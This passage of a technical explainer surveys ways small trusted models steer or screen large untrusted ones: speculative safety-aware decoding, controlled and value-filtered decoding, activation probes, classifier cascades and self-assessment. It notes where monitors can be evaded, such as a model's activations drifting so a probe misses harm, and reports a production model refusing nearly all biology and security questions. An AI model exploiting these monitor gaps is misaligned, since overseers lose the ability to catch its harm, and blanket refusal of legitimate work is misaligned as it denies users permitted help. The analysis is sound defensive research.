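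| Proposed and accepted | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Output | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The small model accepts 60% of the large model's proposals, but the output still follows the small model's probabilities exactly, so the operator pays for a large model and gets text that the small one could have written alone. The swap doesn't save time either, because the large model still writes its proposals one token at a time. A veto this strict wastes the large model's ability, so a useful scheme has to relax it.

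Leviathan and colleagues describe one way to relax the rule, called lenience, in which q is multiplied by a number l between 0 and 1 before it is compared with p. No token can then appear more than 1/l times as often as the verifier would choose it. They intended this to make ordinary speculative decoding faster, but with the roles swapped it would act as a softer veto. With l = 0.5, the output probabilities in the example become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, much closer to the large model's.

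As a safety measure, this cap has two weaknesses. It applies to each token separately, so the allowed increases in probability multiply across a phrase. With l = 0.1, a ten-token phrase could be up to ten billion times as likely as under the small model. The cap also restricts harmful tokens and difficult ones alike. A small model that is bad at arithmetic may give the correct digit a very low probability, and the cap would suppress the right answer.

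### Mixing the two sets of probabilities

Another option is to average the models. If L(z) is the large model's probability for a token z and S(z) the small model's, the mixed score is

F(z) = L(z) + α × (S(z) − L(z))

With α = 0 only the large model determines the scores, and with α = 1 only the small one does. In the example, α = 0.3 gives scores of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, so "for" remains the most likely token. With α = 0.8 the scores are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, and "rangers" becomes the most likely. If the software always picks the token with the highest score, its choice changes from "for" to "rangers" at α = 0.625.

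Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tried this with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model, which they had trained to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer. They measured whether the pair did the same and how well it solved school math problems. Low values of α didn't make the pair safe enough, and high values severely damaged its math. Mixing brings in all of the small model's token probabilities, so a weight large enough to replace "for" with "rangers" can also replace a correct digit with a wrong one.

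### Using the small model's judgment but not its words

In controlled decoding, the small model scores the large model's candidate tokens instead of supplying its own probabilities. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) connected this earlier idea to a precise objective. For each candidate z, the small model estimates V(z), the average reward of the finished answer if the large model continues from z. If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, V(z) is the chance that the finished answer will be safe. StreamGuard instead forecasts the chance that an answer will end up harmful, and uses it to decide when to stop the answer.

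The goal is to find new probabilities π(z) that lead to better answers without moving far from L(z). Mudgal and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of π(z) × ln(π(z)/L(z)) over all tokens. It is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on π, the quantity to maximise is

J = λ × (sum of π(z) × V(z)) − KL(π, L)

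A larger λ puts more weight on the reward. Both parts are sums over the same tokens, so they combine into one:

J = sum of π(z) × ln(L(z) × exp(λV(z)) / π(z))

Let Z be the sum of L(z) × exp(λV(z)) over all tokens, and let π*(z) = L(z) × exp(λV(z)) / Z. These new probabilities add up to 1, and substituting them gives

J = ln Z − KL(π, π*)

Since Z doesn't depend on π, J increases only when the divergence decreases. The divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*. The best policy therefore multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by exp(λV(z)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

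The next table applies this to the example, with invented values for V. The last row shows a later variant, which removes every token whose value is below 0.5.

| | "for" | "rangers" | "many" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a safe ending, V | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reweighted, λ = 2 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Reweighted, λ = 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Filtered at 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

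"Rangers" and "many" are equally safe, so the large model's two-to-one preference between them is the same in every row. The main advantage over mixing is that the large model still chooses among the words that the small model judges will lead to a good ending.

The scorer can learn these values in two ways. In the first, the large model writes answers, and every prefix is labeled with the reward of the answer it came from. These labels are correct on average, because the scorer learns the average reward of answers that share an opening, but the same kind of labeling caused problems for checkers that judge whether text is already harmful. The second way, which Mudgal and colleagues call CD-Q, trains each prefix's score to match the average score one token later, weighted by the large model's probabilities. Only the score of a complete answer is trained directly on the reward. CD-Q can use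 answers from other sources, but it needs the large model's probabilities during training.

In the main experiments, the scorer and the model it steered both came from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. Steering single tokens did little to make answers more helpful and harmless. Generating several blocks of up to 32 tokens and keeping the highest-scoring one worked better, although the reader then has to wait for each block. Noisy scores may explain the difference. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, the two kinds of scorer agreed with the human choice only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for a model that judged whole answers and 50% for guessing. Two blocks usually differ more than two single tokens do, so an error in the score is less likely to reverse their order.

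Mudgal and colleagues also used their scorers on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining the scorers. This worked about as well as having the larger model write several complete answers and a reward model pick the best. The result is encouraging for operators of small checkers, because a scorer that had to be retrained for each new model would take a lot of work to maintain.

### Steering only some of the tokens

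Scoring several candidates at every step takes a lot of compute, and most tokens have little influence on how an answer ends. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore steers only where the large model is uncertain. The method measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −L(z) × ln L(z), which is zero if one token is certain and higher if several are plausible. When entropy is above a threshold, the method reweights the most likely candidates by exp(λV(z)); otherwise, the large model chooses alone.

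Steering 20 to 80% of the tokens usually gave the best results, and steering more sometimes made answers worse. Choosing the tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random. Steering only the beginning of the answer improved safety, but the gains soon levelled off, and this method was less suited to making answers helpful. In tests with smaller scorers, a 4-billion-parameter model steered Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Hu and colleagues report strong results for these pairs, often with fewer tokens steered, but the large model was at most 3.5 times the size of the scorer.

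The scores must come from a model that can judge partial answers. When Hu and colleagues used a method that applies a reward model for whole answers to partial ones, the helpfulness score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 1.81 to −9.57. With a scorer trained on partial answers, it rose to 5.53. The training signal and the grades both came from versions of the same reward model, Skywork, which may inflate the trained scorer's result. GPT-4o's grades showed similar trends in the settings where it was also used as a grader.

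Using entropy to decide when to intervene is risky if the large model is untrusted. The best threshold in these experiments was around 1.0. In the poaching example, the large model's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80 in natural logarithms, so the method would not change "for". A model more strongly inclined to write the guide would have even lower entropy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later in the answer. Their method is better suited to a model that is uncertain between good and bad continuations than to one that gives a bad continuation high probability.

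### A threshold instead of a gentle push

Reweighting cannot reduce a token's probability to zero. If V lies between 0 and 1, λ = 2 changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 7.4, which may not be enough when the large model gives a harmful token a much higher probability than any safe one. Reweighting also changes the probabilities in answers that would have been safe without it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential with a threshold c. Tokens whose value is below c get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities, as in the last row of the table.

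In practice, the software draws several candidates from the large model and takes the first whose score reaches the threshold. If none does, it takes the one with the highest score. The scorer is a probe on the large model's activations, so the large model has to process each candidate before the probe can score it.

If the values are exact, there is a limit on how often the filter interferes with an answer that would have been safe. Let s be the chance that the large model answers a request safely. The share of safe answers that the filter changes is at most

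(c / (1 − c)) × (average of (1 − s) / s)

where the average covers the requests behind the safe answers. If s is 0.9 for every request, a threshold of 0.5 changes at most 11% of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 2.8%. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in the betting method for stopping an answer. Among answers that end safely, the odds of a harmful ending, (1 − V)/V, behave like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, so they rarely grow very large. Because a real probe only estimates V, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold on a sample of safe answers instead.

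The filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5% on the first of three datasets, from 76% to 93.5% on the second and from 86% to 92.5% on the third. Controlled decoding reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. When random errors were added to the scores, the filter stayed ahead in 11 of 12 cases.

The settings make this comparison less impressive. The researchers allowed the filter to interfere with 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers on the three datasets, and the actual rates were close to these targets. They ran controlled decoding with λ = 0.2, which can change the odds between two tokens by only about 22%. They chose these settings to make the two methods comparable under their theory, but the result shows a filter that intervenes often outperforming a very weak form of controlled decoding. The same Llama model also labelled the probe's training data and graded the answers. In tests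 across many settings, the filter kept answers closer to the large model's originals than the other methods did, which is better evidence that it avoids needless changes.

### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, step by step

Wang and colleagues keep the mixing formula but change the weight as the answer develops. Their method, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), uses disagreement between the models as a warning sign. On a harmless request, both models tend to give an answer, so their tokens often match. On a harmful one, the small model tends to refuse while the large one may comply. SSD works as follows:

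1. The small model proposes three tokens, and the large model computes its probabilities for those positions in one run.
2. For each position, the software makes a list of candidate tokens. At first it uses the intersection of the two models' preferences, extending both ranked lists until they have ten tokens in common. If none of the large model's top few tokens is among them, it uses the large model's own top ten, so that the small model can't exclude all the best options.
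3. The software scores the candidates with the mixing formula, using α = 0.3 for the Llama 2 models, and picks the highest score. If the pick matches the small model's proposal, it moves on to the next proposed token. Otherwise it keeps its own pick and discards the remaining proposals.
4. After every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model proposed and the software accepted. The initial threshold is 0.6, so five matches out of seven keep the intersection, while four lead to a switch.
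5. After a switch, the candidates are the union of the two models' top ten tokens, and α rises to 0.8. A refusal that the large model considers very unlikely can now win. If the match ratio recovers, the software switches back.

The paper's pseudocode for step 4 has the comparison backwards, but the explanation and diagram make the intended rule clear.

The table compares the large models with and without SSD. In the safety test, each answer starts with 20 tokens of a harmful reply, and the score is how often the model goes on to produce harmful text. The math score comes from GSM8K, a set of school problems. A language model graded helpfulness from 1 to 5.

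| Large model | Small model | Harmful continuations | Math score | Helpfulness | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 34.2% → 5.8% | 15.9 → 13.7 | 4.15 → 4.08 | × 0.89 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 32.4% → 5.5% | 32.3 → 26.5 | 4.40 → 4.36 | × 0.71 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 68.8% → 10.3% | 24.6 → 22.4 | 4.12 → 3.98 | × 0.92 |
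| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 49.8% → 5.9% | 81.8 → 75.2 | 4.23 → 3.93 | not reported |

The safety gains were large, and SSD hardly increased needless refusals. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 20.0% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects on its own and 20.8% with SSD, as judged by a language model. Counting fixed refusal phrases gave a larger rise, from 26.8% to 30.4%. SSD also made generation faster, though by much less than the two to three times that Leviathan and colleagues achieved with ordinary speculative decoding.

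The 13-billion-parameter model's 18% drop in math score is harder to dismiss, because math problems give a safety method no reason to intervene. Training the large model itself to recover from harmful openings did more damage, cutting Llama 3.1's math score from 81.8 to 10.3. But a drop that large suggests that the training went badly, so it is a weak basis for comparison.

SSD's switching rule also favours tests in which the harm comes first. Each time the software keeps the same scheme, the threshold falls by 0.1, because the two models agree more as an answer grows. After 42 tokens without a switch, the threshold reaches zero, and the software can then switch only if none of the last seven tokens matched. In the poaching answer, the guide starts after 60 harmless tokens, when SSD would be close to its least sensitive. The small model would still have a weight of 0.3, but Wang and colleagues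 found that a low weight alone gave too little protection.

SSD adds the two models' probabilities for each token, so both models must use the same vocabulary. If the large model treats "poaching" as one token and the small model splits it into "poach" and "ing", the small model has no probability for "poaching" to add. TinyLlama shares its vocabulary with Llama 2 and Vicuna but not with Llama 3.1, so the researchers had to train a different small model for the last row of the table. A value scorer could in principle use a different vocabulary, because it returns one number for each candidate and could split the text into its own tokens first.

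### Does ordinary speculative decoding change safety?

Services that use speculative decoding for speed let a small model propose much of their text, and that model may have had less safety training than the large one. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (June 2026), Kadadekar tested whether the small model's tendencies affect the output. Temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen. At zero, the software always takes the large model's most likely token, so it should accept a proposed token only if the two match.

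The main experiment used three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, whose large models had 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. Each pair answered the same questions with and without speculative decoding. Refusal rates on harmful requests were the same both ways, at 79%, 97% and 98%. Under the strict acceptance rule, numerical rounding changed the wording of about 9% of the 2,859 outputs, but only 10 switched between safe and unsafe. Changing the number format altered many more outputs, yet no safety score moved by more than 2.7 percentage points.

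Kadadekar then trained a small Llama model to prefer harmful answers. By itself, it refused only 2% of harmful requests, down from 93%. When it proposed tokens for the unchanged 3-billion-parameter model, all 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the normal small model. This follows from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. For the same reason, a carefully trained small model would have had no more influence than the harmful one, so operators can't make a large model safer just by having a trusted model propose its tokens.

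The study covers only temperature zero. The proof also holds at other temperatures, but Kadadekar didn't test whether the software matches it there. The study also leaves out methods that propose a tree of possible continuations. A run with a 70-billion-parameter model had no matching run without speculative decoding, so it can't show whether speculative decoding changed the model's safety.

The guarantee disappears when a service relaxes the acceptance rule to gain more speed. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six relaxed rules and measured how much of the large model's lead over the small one survived. With Qwen models of 8 and 0.6 billion parameters, an average of 93% of the lead survived in math and 87% in programming, but only 78% and 70% on two sets of safety tests. These figures are noisy, since even the exact rule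 scored between 91% and 102% on the safety tests across the two model families studied. Still, a service that checked only the quality of its answers could miss much of the damage. The first few tokens mattered most, because they often determine whether the model refuses. Applying a stricter rule to those tokens recovered much of the lost safety and kept nearly all of the speed.

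## What do deployed checkers cost, and how well do they work?

Most published results on checkers come from test sets, but Anthropic has also published figures for real traffic. Its system, Constitutional Classifiers++, screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

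### From two classifiers to a probe

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system. The oldest has one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. The second classifier is not given the request, and an answer such as "Yes, that amount would be enough" means little without it. The next version replaces both with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request while the large model is still writing. This classifier is built on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and costs 50% more than the original pair.

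To save money, the researchers then used a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 screens all exchanges and passes about 10% of them to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. In the production version, a linear probe trained with the softmax-weighted loss screens exchanges first and passes on about 5.5%.

| System | Reads every exchange | Reads what is passed on | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
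|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One for requests, one for answers | None | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 classifier | None | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Smaller classifier | Haiku 4.5 classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe | Haiku 4.5 classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop. The comparison is with the 0.38% rate of the first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025 and which added 23.7% to computing costs. The 0.073% in the table comes from a later implementation of the same two-classifier design. The production system's rate is only about a third lower than that, and it is slightly higher than the rates of the two versions before it. These small differences may mean little, because the systems protected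 different Claude models. The fall in computing costs is much larger.

The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. The second stage therefore clears more than 99% of the exchanges it receives. Anthropic's announcement describes the refused requests as harmless, but the paper's figure includes everything the system flagged, so some of the 500 may have been harmful. The paper gives no miss rate for real traffic, which would require finding the harmful answers that the system let through.

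Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

### Where the computing cost comes from

A linear probe needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, using 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

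2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter to process each token. A checker with 4 billion parameters therefore uses about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

Suppose this checker reads only the 5.5% of tokens that the probe passes on. The average cost per token is then

377,000 + 0.055 × 8 billion ≈ 440 million operations

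This is about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the checker on everything. The probe uses less than 0.1% of this reduced total, so the total depends almost entirely on how much the probe passes to the checker. Each additional percentage point adds 80 million operations per token, enough to run about 200 more probes. The saving will be smaller if long conversations trigger the probe more often than short ones, because the 5.5% of exchanges passed on would then contain more than 5.5% of the tokens.

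The same reasoning explains the last step in the table. In the two-stage cascade, the smaller classifier used about 77% of the compute because it read everything. The Haiku 4.5 classifier, which read 10% of the traffic, used the remaining 6.4 or so of the 27.8 units. If the first stage uses almost no compute and the second reads 5.5% of the traffic, the total should be 6.4 × 0.55, or 3.5, which is the reported figure. Replacing the first classifier with a probe saves about 21 of the 24 units, and passing on less traffic saves the rest.

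The cascade contributed less to the earlier drop, from 150 to 27.8, because the newer classifier and more efficient software had already reduced the figure to about a third before the researchers added a first stage.

Anthropic says the system adds about 1% more computation overall when it protects Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a large model that uses less computation per token, because the Haiku classifier uses the same amount per token whichever model it checks.

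### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

When the probe passes on an exchange, its own score still counts. The system combines the raw scores of both checkers:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a raw score of 2 (a probability of 88%) to both a chemistry homework answer and instructions for a weapon. If the text classifier gives the homework −5 and the instructions 3, the final scores are −1.15 (24%) and 2.45 (92%), so the text classifier corrects the probe's mistake on the homework.

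In tests on recorded attempts to obtain weapons information, the probe alone let through fewer harmful answers than the smaller text classifier and almost matched the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of the attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe missed. A probe that read fewer layers did worse. But the full probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers, which makes it better suited to choosing what to check further than to refusing requests by itself.

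The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together did much better than either alone. They also beat a pair of text classifiers that took more compute to run. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the checkers ranked the same exchanges. The two text classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the Haiku classifier and the probe, even though all three were trained on similar data. Averaging two checkers' scores helps only when they miss different harmful answers, because then a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other.

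The experiment doesn't show what the probe detects that the text classifier misses. The researchers also tuned each pair's weights on the same data they used to compare the pairs, so the error rates are probably somewhat too low. This matters less for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the tuned ones.

The laboratory results also suggest larger savings than the production system achieves. On the recorded exchanges, a cascade could outperform the Haiku classifier at a hundredth of the cost. The production system passes on 5.5% of traffic, so its saving is closer to a factor of 18.

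### Can an operator trust a probe that reads an untrusted model?

The probe in the cost example has about 188,000 weights and does nothing but multiply and add. It can't have aims of its own or recognize that someone is testing it, so it easily meets the definition of a trusted checker. However, the untrusted model produces all of the probe's inputs.

A text classifier also depends on the untrusted model's output, but the text has to contain the harmful content to be useful to the reader. A poaching guide, for example, must describe the steps in a form that a poacher can follow. The model's activations don't have to represent those steps in the pattern that the probe learned, and if the pattern changes, the probe's score can fall while the text remains just as harmful.

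Further training can change a model's activations even without any bad intent, so the developer has to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the large model changes. A probe can also inherit the large model's misconceptions, as an editor built on the same weights can.

Anthropic argues that users who try to mislead Claude will find its internal states much harder to manipulate than its final output. The tests of the production system also measured resistance to users, not to a large model trying to mislead the probe. These tests are good evidence that the system limits misuse, but weak evidence that a probe would catch deliberate harm by the model.

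As in any cascade, the second checker, here the text classifier, never reads the exchanges that the probe scores low. An operator could also send it a random 1% of those exchanges, which would raise the cost of the second stage by a little under a fifth. That wouldn't stop most of the harmful answers that the probe missed, but over time it could reveal that the probe was missing a whole type of harm.

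### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes check only the user's prompt, so they can block an answer before its first token but can't detect an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request of 20 tokens makes up 0.002% of a 900,000-token prompt. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests hidden in prompts this long. A probe can instead use the highest score of any token, but then any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens can cause a false alarm. One probe of this type flagged 7.8% of very long harmless prompts, and another flagged 82%.

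The design that the researchers selected averages over short stretches of text. It takes the activations from one middle layer and passes each token's list through a small neural network. The probe then computes two numbers for every token: a value v, which measures evidence of harm, and a weight α, which sets how much that evidence counts. For each stretch of ten tokens, it computes

window score = (sum of α × v) / (sum of α)

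The highest window score determines the result. By default, the probe has ten sets of learned weights for this calculation, so it can detect different signs of harm. One misleading token has less influence than it would under a simple maximum, and a short harmful request can still raise the score in a long prompt.

The table compares this probe with the simple average and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received written instructions to classify the prompts. The conversations are about cybersecurity and span several messages. In the harmful ones, the user's intent becomes clear only gradually.

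| | Selected probe | Simple average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short harmful prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Harmful conversations | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
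| Very long harmful prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |

The selected probe matched Flash on short harmful prompts and raised about half as many false alarms on harmless security questions. It did worse on conversations, missing about a quarter of the harmful ones. It also missed 42% of harmful requests that a language model had reworded to look innocent, compared with 21% for Flash.

These rates partly reflect how the researchers set the thresholds. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss, because almost all real prompts are harmless. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64%, worse than Flash (2.04%) but better than the cheaper Flash Lite (3.71%). The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

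Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on short prompts. Training a more conventional probe on long prompts gave a slightly better score, 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that was also trained without long prompts and scored 2.53%. The differences among the best probes are too small to show which design is best.

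Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in having two thresholds for the probe's score. The probe alone allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Flash checks the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either checker alone. Another setting did slightly better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap.

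Google has since added probes to versions of Gemini that the public uses, and this research informed their design. The published error rates come from test sets, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's refusal rate on real traffic. They suggest that cyberattacks are hard to detect, because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work.

### How many harmless requests an operator is willing to block

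Anthropic has accepted many more refusals in cybersecurity. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, it set a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The classifiers block a large share of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Some requests to fix bugs or configure a firewall can also trigger them by mistake.

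*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards handed about 8% of the tasks in one set of outside tests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions. A second testing company, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Tests contain far more of these questions than everyday traffic does, so the 8% is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Biologists and security engineers are likely to meet refusals more often than an average over all users would suggest.

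The 0.05% rate also covers only one group of dangers. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. If ten classifiers each caused refusals in a different 0.05% of exchanges, the total would be 0.5%. Adding nine more probes would take very little computation, since all ten could use the same activations, but each would pass some traffic to a checker that uses more computation.

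A checker's low error rate on real traffic doesn't cover traffic that never reaches it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. Because there were no logs to consult, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the original transcripts of the affected messages for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

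### When the large model grades its own conversation

Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations, without using a smaller model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction to assess the conversation after each of Claude's answers. Claude then generates an assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason.

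The conversation is still in Claude's key-value cache, so only the instruction and the short assessment need new computation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the overhead at less than 2%.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is a language model with written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models and don't show how much harm both missed. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to write the examples that trained Claude to make the assessments. Some of the agreement may therefore come from learning a similar model's judgments, including its mistakes.

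The method depends heavily on how capable the model is. In the same report's test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of the violations and the largest 96%, at the same false alarm rate. The assessments also worked on kinds of harm missing from the training examples. When Anthropic left out fraud, for example, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. A probe trained on fixed categories may need new examples before it can detect a new kind of harm.

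A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for a checker that stopped answers. It would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, while Constitutional Classifiers++ would refuse about 500 of every million exchanges. Anthropic instead collects the flags in the background and groups them by organization, so reviewers can look for accounts with repeated serious flags. One mistaken flag then has little effect, and a pattern across many conversations can reveal misuse that would be hard to see in any one of them. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

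The drawback of flagging in the background is that the user has already received the answer. Anthropic also tested self-assessment as an immediate block, but this only reduced the success rate of people seeking harmful help from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. An immediate refusal also reveals which request triggered the alarm, unlike a background flag.

Self-assessment also gives up the independence of a separate checker. That may be acceptable when the concern is misuse by the user and the model has no reason to hide it. When the concern is the model's own behaviour, the untrusted model is grading itself, and its greater ability is no longer clearly an advantage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring for the company's own agents: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

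## How much weaker can the checker be than the model it checks?

A checker can be far smaller than the large model if it only has to recognise forbidden content. SCM, for example, scored almost as well with 0.5 billion parameters as with 7 billion. A weak checker has a much harder time finding mistakes in the large model's reasoning, because it may have to work out the right answer itself. Good results on forbidden content are therefore no evidence that a checker can judge correctness.

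### When checking is easier than doing

Lean is a formal language for mathematical proofs. A fairly simple program checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed rules, so the check works no matter how capable the model that found the proof is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) gives Lean as an example of a checker that is perfect but can't process every mathematical proof. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

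A rule against telephone numbers is similar, because a program can look for the pattern. Enforcing a ban on a topic takes more judgment, but a checker can recognise a poaching guide without knowing whether the traps would work.

Suppose the large model has to solve x² = 3x. It divides both sides by x, gets x = 3 and builds 20 more lines on that result. Dividing by x is valid only if x isn't zero, so the model has lost the solution x = 0. Every later line follows correctly from the one before, so a checker that looks for odd or contradictory statements will find none. The same problem arises in unfamiliar code, where a command that deletes old files may be right or wrong depending on how a distant part of the program names them.

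Checking facts may be no easier than recalling them. A checker that doesn't know when a bridge opened can't tell a right date from a wrong one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study in which the Qwen-2 model was no better at checking answers than at producing them on one set of factual questions.

The two kinds of task can overlap. Whether a chemical recipe is dangerous may depend on whether it would work, in which case applying a content rule also requires expert knowledge.

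### Cheap judges on current models

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and probabilities without writing an explanation. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, against about $12 for GPT-6. It came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and whether supplied evidence supports an answer, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. It also trailed by 13.5 points on pairs in which the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

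JEV's probabilities usually indicated which cases it needed help with. When it was at least 90% confident, JEV and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate, so the researchers built a cascade that sent less certain cases to GPT-6. The cascade sent 25% of cases to GPT-6 in a set of mostly ordinary comparisons and 65% in JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions with objectively right answers. On two further sets of correctness questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to send it 74% of cases, which saved only a quarter of the cost. An operator checking one of the strongest models may also have no trusted judge as capable as GPT-6 to send cases to.

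A reference answer makes the task easier, because the judge only has to compare two texts. When given a reference, the best fast judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) did nearly as well as a slower reasoning judge at about a sixteenth of the cost. But someone has to supply a correct reference, and for hard questions the untrusted model may be the only one that can. On long inputs, even the strongest fast judges trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

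### Better models make mistakes that are harder to find

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check solutions written by all 15, without reference answers. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which has less than half as many parameters as the checker. Parameter counts are therefore a poor measure of how much weaker a checker is than the model it checks.

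Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice. Strong models more often make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, as in the x² = 3x example. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for surface errors in the solutions and found fewer as the solvers improved.

Suppose a weak solver gets 40 problems out of 100 wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. With the miss rates above, about 13 of the weak solver's mistakes get through and about 8 of the strong one's. The strong solver still leaves the reader with fewer mistakes, but the checker catches only about 2 of them, compared with about 27 of the weak solver's.

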